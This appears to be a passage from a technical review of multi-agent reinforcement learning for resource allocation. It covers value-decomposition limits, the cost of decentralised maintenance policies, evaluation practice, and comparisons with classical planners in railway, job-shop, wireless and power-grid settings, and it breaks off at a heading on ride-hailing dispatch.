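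Agents that rate each action by its best possible outcome can fail to coordinate when there are several best joint actions. In a game from Claus and Boutilier, two joint actions give a reward of 10, and agents that aim for different ones receive a penalty. Agents that considered only the best possible outcome did poorly, while those that also considered how likely their partner was to match their choice reached a reward of 10 every time.

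### Why value decomposition can miss the optimum

VDN estimates the team's value as a sum of one value per agent, which is exact only if changing one agent's action yields the same gain whatever the others do. The Climb Game violates this condition because agent 1 gains 41 by switching from B to A if agent 2 chooses A, but loses 37 if agent 2 chooses B. When all nine action pairs are equally common in the data, the closest additive fit values the best pair at −9.2 and the safe pair at 8.8. In the best VDN run by Bhustali and colleagues, the estimate for the best pair was −8.95, and the agents settled on a pair worth 6.

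QMIX allows more general combinations, but each agent's ranking of its own actions must stay the same whatever the other agents choose. The Climb Game has no such ranking, because whether agent 1 should prefer A or B depends on the other agent's action. QMIX can still rank the best pair of actions first by misestimating the values of other pairs. When all pairs occur equally often, the smallest total squared error for such a fit is about 1,460, compared with about 1,146 for a fit that ranks the pairs worth 5 and 6 highest, so training favours the wrong answer. A few QMIX runs did reach the best reward of 11, which Bhustali and colleagues attribute to coincidence.

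The same thing happens in maintenance. Suppose two components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 240. A parallel system needs only one working component, while a series system needs both.

| Joint action | Parallel system | Series system |
|---|---|---|
| Repair neither | −240 | −240 |
| Repair only component 1 | −50 | −290 |
| Repair only component 2 | −30 | −270 |
| Repair both | −80 | −80 |

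In the parallel system it is best to repair only component 2. But in both systems the closest additive fit gives repairing an advantage of 70 for agent 1 and 90 for agent 2, so VDN repairs both components and spends 80 instead of 30. Bhustali and colleagues prove this for any large failure cost. They also prove that QMIX cannot represent the parallel rewards exactly. That alone does not force a wrong choice, but in this example the monotonic fit with the smallest error also leads to repairing both.

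Newer decomposition methods relax these restrictions without removing the problem. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study which joint actions are stable, meaning that training which currently favours an action continues to favour it. They found a different weakness in each of three successors to QMIX:

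- In WQMIX, which gives less weight to errors on inferior actions, the best joint action is sometimes not stable at all.
- QPLEX, which can represent any joint value, also has stable points at inferior actions.
- In ResQ, which adds a correction term, only the best action is stable, but weakly, so training can find it and lose it again.

Their own remedy works in rounds. After each round, the algorithm subtracts the reward of the current joint action from the rewards of all the others and sets negative results to zero. In the Climb Game, a round that ends on a joint action with a reward of 7 would leave the best pair with a value of 4 and the other eight with 0. QMIX can represent those values exactly, so the next round can find the optimum. But the method needs a good estimate of the best pair's reward, so the agents must have tried that pair. Tao and colleagues report better results than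 existing methods in matrix games, predator–prey tasks and StarCraft, but did not test an allocation problem.

### Measuring the price of decentralisation

To measure how far learned policies are from the best one, Bhustali and colleagues built maintenance problems small enough for a central solver. Each system has four components, each managed by its own agent, and works as long as at least k components work. It is a series system with no redundancy when k = 4 and a parallel system with three spare components when k = 1.

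At each step a component is undamaged, damaged or failed, and its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Repairs cost between 30 and 90 and inspections between 3 and 8, with an extra charge of 4 for sending out a crew. Each step also adds a penalty of 750 times the probability that the system is down. Agents learn about damage only through inspections, which are 80% to 90% accurate for working components. Each decentralised agent sees only the probabilities of its own component's three states, except under DCMAC, where every agent sees these probabilities for all components. With a discount factor of 0.8, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about a tenth of its full value.

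The researchers define the price of decentralisation as the extra cost of a decentralised policy, as a percentage of the cost of the best central policy. They approximated the best policy with SARSOP, a solver that uses the full model of the system. They also tuned a heuristic by searching over how often to inspect, how many components to inspect and how much damage should trigger a repair. They ran each learning algorithm with ten seeds. The table gives the extra cost of the best run in percent.

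| Method | 4 of 4 must work | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central joint Q-learning | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Central joint actor-critic | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| DCMAC | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Local actors, central critic | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| MAPPO | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| IPPO | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| QMIX | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| VDN | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
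| Independent actor-critic | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Mean of the seven decentralised methods | 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Tuned heuristic | 22.1 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 39.2 |

The mean gap rose from 0.3% with no redundancy to 10.3% with the most redundancy. The same trend appeared with two and three components, with a lower failure cost, without the crew charge, and when the researchers repeated part of the experiment using a standard software library.

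The best run of every decentralised method also beat the heuristic in all four systems. In the parallel system, 68 of the 70 decentralised runs beat it. But the heuristic applies one rule to all components, whereas good policies for this system let the two most expensive ones fail. The best decentralised policy, with a gap of 6.3%, repairs components 1 and 2 every five steps, at staggered times, and never inspects anything. An engineer who searched over separate repair intervals for each component would have found this timetable without any learning.

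### Why redundancy hurts

In a series system, every component has to work, so a failed one needs repair almost regardless of what the other agents do. In a parallel system, a repair is very valuable if all the other components are failing, but almost worthless if another agent already maintains one. The agents therefore have to divide up the roles, which they can reasonably do in several ways.

Suppose n components have failed, the system needs only one working component, each repair costs 30 and a system failure costs 240. Ideally, one agent makes the repair, at a cost of 30. If the agents cannot agree on which one should act, and each repairs with the same probability, the lowest expected cost is 56 with two agents, 75 with four and 92 with a hundred. The extra cost comes from duplicate repairs and the chance that nobody makes a repair.

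Most learners in the study broke this symmetry. But two of the ten independent actor-critic runs in the parallel system ended with a cost of about 222, which is exactly the cost if no agent ever repairs or inspects anything. The central reference had a cost of 50.4. Each agent may have learned early that its own repairs made little difference while others were still repairing at random. Elsewhere, the causes of the losses included too many repairs, badly timed inspections and extra crew charges.

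### What the gap measures

The price of decentralisation reflects both restricted information and errors in the learning algorithm. With three of four components required, the average decentralised method was 2.2% above the reference, while the central learners were 2.6% and 2.9% above it, so probably none of that 2.2% gap is due to decentralisation.

In the parallel system, the central learners came within 1%, so decentralisation seems to matter. But DCMAC, whose agents see everything, had a gap of 6.8%. Agents with the same information could in principle each carry out their part of the best central policy, so this gap comes from learning. The best method with purely local information did slightly better, at 6.3%. The study therefore gives little evidence that local information itself worsens performance. Most of the loss seems to come from agents learning their parts of a joint decision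 separately.

The SARSOP reference is also imperfect because the solver ran out of time after 48 hours. It had bounded the parallel system's minimum cost between 43.67 and 51.82, and its policy cost 50.41. If the true minimum were 43.67, the 6.3% gap would be 22.7%.

Bhustali and colleagues also selected results in a way that favours the learners. They evaluated each run at 11 points during training and kept the best policy, then used only the best of ten runs for each method in the headline averages. With each method's median run instead, the mean gap in the parallel system would be 15.9% rather than 10.3%. Picking the best checkpoint adds little error here because each evaluation averaged 100,000 simulated episodes. With only 100 episodes, the best-scoring of 11 equally good policies would by chance look about 5% cheaper than it was.

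It is uncertain whether results from four components apply to hundreds. If a large system consists of separate groups of four, costs and losses grow in proportion, so the percentage loss stays the same. If many components can replace one another, the agents have more ways to duplicate or neglect work, although in the repair example above the loss levelled off as the number of agents grew. Learning also gets noisier with more agents. Bhustali and colleagues leave open how large the gap is in larger systems, because no solver can compute the reference solution. Their study does establish that learners can lose 10% or more in a tiny system with ample training, and that comparing them only with a heuristic would have hidden this loss.

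### Sensitivity to seeds

The ten runs of each method in the parallel system differed only in their seeds. Their costs were as follows.

| Method | Best run | Median | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central joint Q-learning | 50.8 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| DCMAC | 53.8 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Local actors, central critic | 53.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| MAPPO | 54.2 | 56.8 | 65.7 |
| IPPO | 54.8 | 55.9 | 62.6 |
| QMIX | 56.7 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
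| VDN | 58.2 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Independent actor-critic | 57.9 | 65.9 | 222.2 |

DCMAC is consistent but always misses the optimum because it tends to maintain only one component where two would be better, so running more seeds would not improve it. MAPPO is less consistent, with some good runs and others that cost over 20% more. Its best run beats IPPO's but its median is worse, so their ranking depends on which measure a researcher uses.

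A study that uses only a few seeds can miss a complete failure. Two of the ten independent actor-critic runs had no maintenance at all, and a random sample of three runs would have missed both of them 47% of the time. Some studies still use this few runs. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports three per configuration and discloses that its code never passed the seeds to the random number generators. The three runs are therefore independent samples, but nobody can reproduce a particular one exactly.

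Part of this variation comes from the credit assignment problem, since the other agents' actions add noise to a team reward. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, address this noise, which grows with the number of agents. They take a target state from an analytical model, such as balanced loads across a data centre's servers, and give each agent a second learning signal that measures whether its own action moved the system towards that target. If a server is at 90% of capacity and its target is 60%, the signal discourages sending it another job, whatever happened on the other servers. The variance of this signal does not grow with the number of agents. In simulated cloud scheduling and power dispatch, training converged within 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents.

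The method needs a model good enough that moving towards its target always improves performance. Yang and Liu also prove that, under their assumptions, the extra signal does not change the points at which learning can stop. This preserves any good stopping points, but it also means the method provides no way to escape a poor one.

### Sensitivity to settings

Hyperparameters are settings that the designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or network size. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied 15 of them, one at a time, for MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. The 18 tasks included traffic signals and voltage control in power grids. They report 82,620 experiments, but they counted each policy once for each of 27 test conditions, which implies about 3,000 training runs.

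In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter affected performance more than changing the algorithm. A comparison of a new, carefully tuned method with an older one at its default settings may therefore reflect the tuning more than the methods. Choosing the best settings for each task raised performance by an average of 53% under normal conditions and 35% during disturbances. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings by their scores on the same tasks.

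Some settings helped fairly generally, most consistently a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor, which lets the critic's estimates catch up before the policy changes again. The effect of other settings depended on the task. Parameter sharing, for example, again helped in StarCraft battles but did harm when each agent controlled part of a simulated robot. Even the general advice does not always hold. Leaky ReLU, a type of activation function, improved results when it was the only change but tended to worsen them slightly when combined with other changes.

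Tuning can't fix every coordination failure. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that shared a Q-network stopped cooperating when exploration was strong. Changing the network size, replay buffer, discount factor, loss function or optimiser did not restore cooperation, in tests with 30 seeds per setting. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that more exploration generally helped MAPPO and HAPPO, so whether exploration helps or hurts depends on the algorithm and the task.

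### Performance that falls during training

A learning curve can decline because the other agents keep changing, because a noisy update damages a good policy, or because old data dominate the replay buffer. Bhustali and colleagues found that the best policy of a run could occur at any point in training. Two of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested got worse the longer they trained on simulated roads with incidents.

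The usual protection is to save policies regularly during training and keep the best one. Li and colleagues compared this with keeping the final policy, which they say existing software does. The saved policy was 2.9% better under normal conditions and 13.6% better during disturbances. Part of this gain is automatic, because they selected policies by the same combined score they reported, and the best of several scores cannot be lower than the last. But performance under disturbances kept changing after normal performance had levelled off, so a flat learning curve under normal conditions does not show that performance under disturbances has settled.

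Saving the best policy requires testing each candidate thoroughly, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real road or power grid. Conditions there may also have changed by the time an operator restores an older policy.

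## Tests against classical methods: baselines, scale and speed

Whether a learned policy beats classical methods depends heavily on which classical method the researchers chose and how well they tuned it. In a 2020 train-scheduling contest that gave both sides the same information and time limits, a planner clearly beat every learning-based entry. There is better evidence that learned policies are faster, since a trained policy can decide within a fraction of a millisecond.

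### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a learned allocation policy has to meet five conditions:

- The researchers compare it with a method that operators would really use, and tune both with equal care.
- Both sides have the same information and computing time, or the study states the difference.
- The study gives a bound on the best achievable result.
- It includes enough training runs to separate a real difference from chance.
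- The test conditions are new to both sides.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, measured how much the choice of baseline can matter. They re-tested a learned autoscaler, a controller that decides how many copies of a cloud service to run. When readings arrived 10 seconds late, its cost was 965 units lower than that of the simple threshold rule included with its software. They then replaced the rule with an equivalent of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud services, which ignores small deviations and waits before removing copies. Against this baseline, the learned controller's advantage fell to 23 units, and without the delay the standard autoscaler had the lower cost. The original advantage came mostly from the threshold rule's poor handling of late readings.

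The same study covers Decima, a learned scheduler for computing clusters with a published improvement of 21%. The released code omits the strong baselines from the original experiments. Khilji and colleagues measured an improvement of 3.0% over the best baseline it includes. These tests concern learning in general rather than MARL, but MARL studies choose their baselines in the same way.

The result also depends on the baseline in *ARGOS* (2026), another study of controllers for computing services. A deep Q-network and PPO both beat a fixed mid-range setting with every seed, but on average they did worse than a reactive threshold rule. They also did worse than the best fixed setting, which the researchers had tuned in advance for each type of workload.

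One inventory control study includes both weak and strong baselines. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a new single-agent algorithm, AA-PDA, on a supply chain with several stages. Unmet demand is either filled later (backlog) or lost (lost sales). The table gives average returns.

| Method | Backlog | Lost sales |
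|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the demand in advance | 546.8 | 542.7 |
| Linear programming, re-solved each period | 508.0 | 485.4 |
| PPO | 496.4 | 447.4 |
| AA-PDA | 491.6 | 472.3 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 388.0 | 378.5 |
| Derivative-free search | 360.9 | 364.3 |

With backlogs, AA-PDA earned 27% more than mixed-integer programming but 3% less than linear programming, so a study with only one of these baselines could have found it either better or worse than classical methods. AA-PDA earned 90% as much as the oracle, which has perfect foresight, so it was at most 10% below the best real policy. Gao and colleagues took the classical figures from a 2020 study rather than rerunning the methods. They point out that the learned policies' returns varied much less than the classical methods' returns. But even the oracle's returns had a standard deviation of about 30, compared with 7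 to 17 for the learners, so the two studies may have averaged their results differently.

Researchers can also obtain a bound by solving small problems exactly. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) does this for allocation problems in which an adversary chooses the requests. In a small online linear program, the best achievable revenue was 20.0. A neural policy earned 19.8 and the baseline 15.0. In a large one, the neural policy earned 205 and the baseline 121, but no exact solution was available, so it is unknown how far either fell short of the best achievable revenue.

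Comparisons also need enough runs. If two algorithms are equally good and their results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10%, their averages over five runs each will differ by more than 6% in about a third of comparisons. With 30 runs each, this happens only about 2% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of results on Atari video games by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once they accounted for this uncertainty. They recommend confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. That measure suits researchers comparing algorithms, but it can hide failures that matter to an operator. In the maintenance study by Bhustali and colleagues, for example, it would exclude the two actor-critic runs that never repaired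 anything.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against tuning on the final test scenarios and recommends using a separate set to choose settings. The same applies to classical methods, since an engineer can also overfit a signal timetable to one traffic pattern.

### Audits of MARL experiments

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. About 40% of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter. Win rates for QMIX in the same StarCraft battle differed widely between papers, even when the software version, training time and all other stated details matched.

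Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of test problems can decide the outcome. They reanalysed the original data from the StarCraft benchmark, which covered four algorithms on 14 battle maps, and confirmed that QMIX beat VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common kind of selection, QMIX no longer had an advantage and VDN appeared to need less training data. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14, so researchers who choose after seeing the results have a good chance of finding a favourable set.

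*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that added 29 papers from April to December 2022, found little improvement. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and a fifth of the new papers did not state how they combined their results. Independent learners, a simple and useful baseline, had become rarer. One improvement was that researchers had moved to harder StarCraft battles; the best win rates on most of the popular maps were already close to 100% by 2021.

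More recent work questions what these benchmarks test. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios, including StarCraft-style battles, Hanabi and simulated robots. Only 43% of the scenarios required memory for high returns. The researchers also measured how much an agent's history reveals about its next action beyond what the current observation reveals. In information theory, this quantity is the conditional mutual information

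I(history; action | observation),

which is zero if the history adds nothing. It was positive for all the learned policies, so agents relied on their history even where it did not improve their results. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for one of the strengths that Hady and colleagues claim for MARL, the ability to work from incomplete observations.

These three audits cover comparisons among learning methods, mostly in games, so more seeds and better statistics would not show whether any learner beats a classical method. Khilji and colleagues blame publication incentives for the lack of tests against classical methods in cloud computing, saying that reviewers reward gains over convenient baselines. They call for the kinds of baselines operators run, disturbances specified before the experiment, and separate reporting of operational measures.

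### The argument from scale

Most classical optimisers do not list every combination of actions, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for them. The usual argument that classical methods cannot handle large systems nevertheless starts from that number. Twenty agents with five actions each have 5²⁰ joint actions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, which is too many for a central Q-learner that stores one value for each joint action.

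In the assignment problem, for example, an operator has to give each of n workers a different one of n tasks, as when a ride-hailing platform matches drivers with passengers. There are n! possible assignments, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20. The Hungarian algorithm, a classical method from the 1950s, finds the best one, and modern versions take time proportional to n³, which is only 8,000 for n = 20.

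Such algorithms can use prices to prove that an assignment is optimal without checking the other assignments. Suppose three tasks have the following values.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Worker 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Worker 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Giving A to worker 1, C to worker 2 and B to worker 3 is worth 17. If tasks A, B and C are priced at 5, 3 and 0, worker 1 can keep at most 4 after paying for a task, worker 2 at most 3 and worker 3 at most 2, for a total of at most 9. The prices add up to 8 in every assignment, so no assignment can be worth more than 9 + 8 = 17.

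Large problems are also easier when agents interact little. If 20 agents with five actions each do not affect one another, an optimiser can check 20 × 5 = 100 actions separately. If they stand in a line and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbours, dynamic programming can find the best joint action by checking 19 × 25 = 475 pairs of actions. It works along the line and stores the best result for each action of the latest agent.

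Dynamic programming becomes impractical when too many agents interact. On a square grid of 400 agents, it must store a result for every combination of actions along a row of 20, which is again 9.5 × 10¹³ entries. The claim about scale therefore holds for exact methods when interactions are dense, choices come in whole units, and no price or other shortcut allows the choices to be made separately. Many scheduling problems meet these conditions, and long horizons and random events make them harder still.

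Learners also struggle with problems that lack structure. If only one of the 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions earned a reward and there were no clues to which one, trial and error would be no better than listing them all. Learning works when similar situations have similar good answers, and classical heuristics rely on the same regularity. For large problems, the relevant comparison is therefore usually with an approximate classical method, such as a greedy rule or a limited search.

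Once trained, local policies scale well. Each agent evaluates its own policy, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of agents and can be done in parallel. Max-pressure control scales the same way and needs no training. MARL's advantage therefore has to come from making better decisions with similar computation, or from making decisions nearly as good as a slow optimiser's in less time.

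### The Flatland railway contest

Flatland is a simplified railway on a grid that the Swiss Federal Railways and the competition platform AIcrowd developed to find new ways of rescheduling trains. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a contest open to both classical planners and learning methods.

Each train has five actions: go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before. Trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the episode. Random breakdowns also stop trains for 20 to 50 steps. An episode ends when all trains have arrived or after 8(w + h + n/c) steps, where w and h are the width and height of the grid, n is the number of trains and c the number of cities. The score for one railway is

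1 − (average travel time) / (maximum number of steps),

and trains that never arrive count as travelling for the maximum time. For example, seven trains on a 30 × 30 grid with two cities have 508 steps. If they all arrive after 127 steps, the score is 0.75.

The organisers ran each entry on the same hidden series of increasingly difficult railways. Entries had 10 minutes for initial planning on each railway, 10 seconds for each step, four processor cores and eight hours in total. The final score was the sum of the scores on all railways, so it rewarded fast computation as well as good schedules. Every entry could read the full state of the simulator, but not the breakdown rates.

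The table shows results for the four entries that Laurent and colleagues describe in detail. The last column is the score divided by the number of railways.

| Entry | Score | Trains that arrived | Railways attempted | Score per railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning planner | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 | 0.82 |
| Best learner | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 | 0.64 |
| Second-best learner | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 | 0.79 |
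| Fourth-best learner | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 | 0.56 |

The planner got through more railways within the eight hours than any learning method, so the learning methods did not have the speed advantage their advocates would expect. The planner also had the highest average score, even though the later railways were harder.

The winning team avoided the huge number of joint actions by planning one train at a time. Its program, written in C++, worked as follows:

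1. It put the trains in order of priority and found the shortest path for each one that did not conflict with the paths already planned.
2. It repeatedly selected some of the trains, planned their paths again, and kept the new paths if they reduced total travel time.
3. When a train broke down, it held other trains back so that every junction kept its planned order of trains. This rule prevents deadlocks. The program then replanned some of the affected trains to avoid unnecessary waiting.
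4. On the largest railways, it planned only some of the trains at the start and added the others later.

Planning in a fixed order can miss the best schedule, so the second step helped. But a simple version with priority planning and the rule for breakdowns scored 282.6, 68 points more than the best learner. The refinements added only about 15 points in total.

The best learner used PPO with parameter sharing. Each train observed the tracks ahead as a small tree of switches, and nearby trains exchanged learned messages. The reward was a small bonus for getting closer to the destination, plus 10 for arriving and minus 5 for a deadlock. To avoid overcrowding, the team trained a separate classifier to predict the probability that a train would arrive. A train could depart only if that probability exceeded a threshold, which started at 0.92 and fell over time. The other two learners also relied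 on hand-designed rules, such as a traffic light that let only one train at a time into a cluster of switches.

Laurent and colleagues attribute the planner's lead to its central search, which can coordinate many trains in complex situations. In the learners' runs, one deadlock could cause others, and the teams found it hard to decide what each train should observe. The best learner had also trained on fairly small railways, and its developers noted that it might perform worse on larger ones.

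The contest meets most conditions of a fair test. All teams had the same information, hardware and time limits, the test railways were hidden, and the learning methods had no limit on training time beforehand. However, each approach had only a few strong teams, so the ranking partly reflects the teams' skill and effort. The contest also did not test MARL where it should be most useful, in systems where no central computer has access to all the information.

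### A two-level learner for the same railway

Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, divide the task between two learned policies. A dispatching policy decides when a train enters the network. A routing policy decides at the switches whether the train follows its planned path, takes another or stops. They argue that a single policy learns dispatching poorly because a train departs only once but makes many decisions on the way. They trained both policies to imitate successful decisions from a tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the simulator.

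The tests covered railways with 7 to 80 trains, with 50 episodes for each of five sizes. With 7 and 10 trains, a baseline that plans routes in order of priority brought the most trains to their destinations. In denser traffic, the two-level learner did best. With 80 trains, about half arrived, and on average no more than four were stuck in a deadlock. Most of the others probably never departed, since the dispatching policy holds trains back when the network is crowded.

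It is doubtful whether this learner beat the full method that won in 2020. Castagna and colleagues label their planning baseline as the winning team's method, but describe it only as a planner that finds collision-free paths in order of priority. They do not say whether it included the rule for breakdowns, the repeated improvement of paths or the delayed planning of some trains. Something seems to have been missing, because the baseline's trains often ended in deadlocks, whereas the winning team's rule for breakdowns guarantees that every train can eventually reach its destination.

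Castagna and colleagues attribute the baseline's weaker results to train speed. In their tests every train moves one cell per step, which puts about 64 of the 80 trains in operation at the busiest time, compared with 46 when speeds vary. They assume the original planner was designed for varying speeds. But according to Laurent and colleagues, trains in the contest also moved one cell per step, so speed alone may not explain the difference. Settling the question would require running the original winning program and the new learner on the same railways under the contest's time limits. Both would also need the same goal, because Castagna and colleagues put arrivals and avoiding deadlocks ahead of short travel times.

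### Speed against quality in a job shop

In a job shop, each job has to visit several machines in its own order, and the scheduler decides which job each machine processes next. In *Learning in the Tropics*, Addad (2026) compared a learned policy with planners and simple rules. One policy makes the decisions for the whole shop, so the comparison tests learning in general rather than MARL.

Jobs repeat in eight rounds, and each has a due date in every round. The penalty for a job is the square of its deviation from the due date, tripled if the job is late. The policy scores each waiting operation by a weighted sum of seven features, such as how soon it could start and how much work the job still needs, which makes it much simpler than a neural network. Training took about 6 to 11 seconds per seed.

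Addad used two planners that look one round ahead. The myopic planner minimises only the cost of the current round, so it may delay a job that would finish early, even if this keeps a machine busy into the next round. The stronger planner also accounts for when each machine becomes free, and chooses among 300 randomised schedules plus those of the simple rules. All methods had the same information about processing times. The table gives the average cost for exact processing times and the computing time per round.

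| Method | 3 jobs, 3 machines | 6 jobs, 4 machines | 10 jobs, 5 machines | Milliseconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule | 12,910 | 40,303 | 122,120 | about 0.04 |
| Myopic planner | 18,039 | 40,976 | 210,225 | 0.1–2.9 |
| Stronger planner | 9,728 | 14,250 | 46,444 | 7.4–9.1 |
| Learned policy | 9,807 | 18,428 | 52,433 | 0.05 |
| Learned policy with search | 9,777 | 11,251 | 30,489 | 2.1–3.0 |

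The learned policy made decisions 150 to 190 times faster than the stronger planner. On the smallest shops with exact processing times, their costs were almost equal. On the larger shops, including versions with random variation in processing times, the policy's cost was 13% to 37% higher, though the difference was statistically clear only with that variation. If Addad had compared the policy with only the myopic planner and the simple rules, it would have appeared to cut costs by 24% to 62%.

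The result also illustrates why the number of possible schedules can be a misleading measure of a problem's difficulty. With ten jobs and five machines, the machines can process the jobs in (10!)⁵ orders, or about 6 × 10³², though many of these would cause a deadlock. The stronger planner examined only about 300 schedules and still beat the learned policy on average.

Which method is better depends on the time available. In 0.05 milliseconds, the stronger planner could examine only about two schedules, so under such a limit the learned policy should be compared with the simple rules, which it beats. But if a machine takes minutes to process a part, a nine-millisecond delay does not matter, and the operator should choose the better schedule. The time saved could matter in a simulation with millions of decisions or in a system that must respond within a millisecond.

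The last row of the table shows a combination of the two approaches, in which the policy proposes 100 schedules and a model of the shop selects the best one. In five of six settings, its average cost was 8% to 34% lower than the stronger planner's, and it took about a third of the time. On the largest shops with exact processing times, however, the combination had the lower cost in only 38% of the test cases, so its better average there came from cases in which the planner did very badly.

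The study does not compute a bound on the optimum. Addad notes that a planner with a longer horizon or an integer program could outperform the planners tested. The results cover one family of small, randomly generated shops, with 40 test cases per setting.

### Power control in wireless networks

In a wireless network, speed matters more because radio conditions can change within milliseconds. A user who transmits with more power gets a stronger signal through but causes more interference for others. Schwarz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Wireless Systems*, compared three ways to learn power levels that maximise the lowest data rate of any active user:

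- A central learner observes the previous data rates of all users and sets everyone's power.
- With centralised training and decentralised execution, all users run the same policy. Each observes its own previous rate and those of its neighbours.
- With partly federated learning, each user trains its own network on the lowest rate in its neighbourhood. Users periodically combine the early layers of their networks through a central computer.

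Schwarz kept one test small enough for an exhaustive search, which gives the best achievable result. When all users selfishly transmitted at full power, the lowest rate fell. Letting each user observe only the nearest 40% of the others was also not enough. In another test, a fifth of the users switched between active and inactive, and federated learning adapted quickly. Schwarz says the agents must infer interference from data rates alone, which makes learning too slow for direct use in a real network. He therefore proposes training them in simulation first.

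A classical optimiser can often solve this problem without an exhaustive search. A user's data rate rises with the ratio of its received signal to interference plus noise. Suppose that, at full power, user 1's signal reaches its receiver at strength 1 and user 2's at strength 0.2. Each interferes with the other at strength 0.1, and noise is also 0.1. The ratios are then 1/0.2 = 5 and 0.2/0.2 = 1. If user 1 reduces its power to a fraction p, the ratios become 5p and 0.2/(0.1p + 0.1). They are equal at p ≈ 0.31, where both are about 1.53, which raises the lower ratio by about half.

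With more users and fixed receivers, the requirement that every ratio be at least t is a set of linear constraints on the power levels. An optimiser can test one value of t with a linear program, then raise or lower t until it finds the largest feasible value. But it needs the signal strength from every user to every receiver. With fifty users and fifty receivers, that is 2,500 values, and some may be out of date by the time the solver finishes.

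Maximising the total data rate is harder because the problem is not convex. A standard classical method is WMMSE (weighted minimum mean-square error), which alternates between updating the receivers, a set of weights and the transmitters. It converges to a solution that small changes cannot improve, but this may not be the best one. A central version needs all the signal strengths. WMMSE is a demanding reference if researchers give it perfect, current values while the agents use delayed local measurements. To find out which would work better in a real network, they also have to run WMMSE with delayed values and include the time it takes to collect them.

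### Voltage control in power grids

The same question about information arises in local power grids, where solar panels can push the voltage too high. Their inverters can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which oscillates between the grid and the equipment without doing useful work. One common classical baseline, optimal power flow, calculates the best settings for all inverters at once. Another, droop control, has each inverter absorb reactive power in proportion to how far its own voltage exceeds the normal level.

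| Method | Information in use | Model of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal power flow | Loads and generation across the grid | In use |
| Droop control | The inverter's own voltage | Only for choosing the slope |
| MARL with local policies | Measurements near each inverter | In training, through a simulator |

A learned policy that uses only local measurements is useful if it performs almost as well as optimal power flow. If it beats droop control, that result depends on how the researchers chose the droop slope, which sets how strongly each inverter responds.

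Suppose the normal voltage is 1 and the upper limit is 1.05. Without control, the voltage is 1.03 at an inverter near the substation and 1.06 at another at the far end of the line. Each unit of reactive power that the near inverter absorbs lowers both voltages by 0.1. Each unit that the far inverter absorbs lowers the near voltage by 0.1 and its own by 0.3. If both use droop control with a slope of 1, the voltages settle at about 1.023 and 1.044, and the inverters absorb 0.068 units in total. Optimal power flow would meet the limit with about half as much, 0.033 units, all absorbed by the far inverter. Droop control gives the same result if the near inverter has a slope of 0 and the far one a slope of 2/3.

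These slopes are ideal only for one combination of sun and demand, whereas a learned policy could respond differently in other conditions. To measure that benefit, researchers should tune the slopes in the simulator where the agents train, over the same range of conditions. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of tuning for an advantage of MARL.

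## Learning combined with a classical optimiser

In a hybrid design, a learning algorithm estimates a quantity that a classical method needs but lacks, and the classical method then makes the allocation and keeps it feasible. The ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft tested this design in live operation. They added learned estimates of a driver's future earnings to their matching systems and measured gains over matching based only on present conditions. But a central computer makes the matches, so these trials are weak evidence for MARL. Other hybrids leave the decisions to local controllers or the agents.

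### How ride-hailing dispatch works

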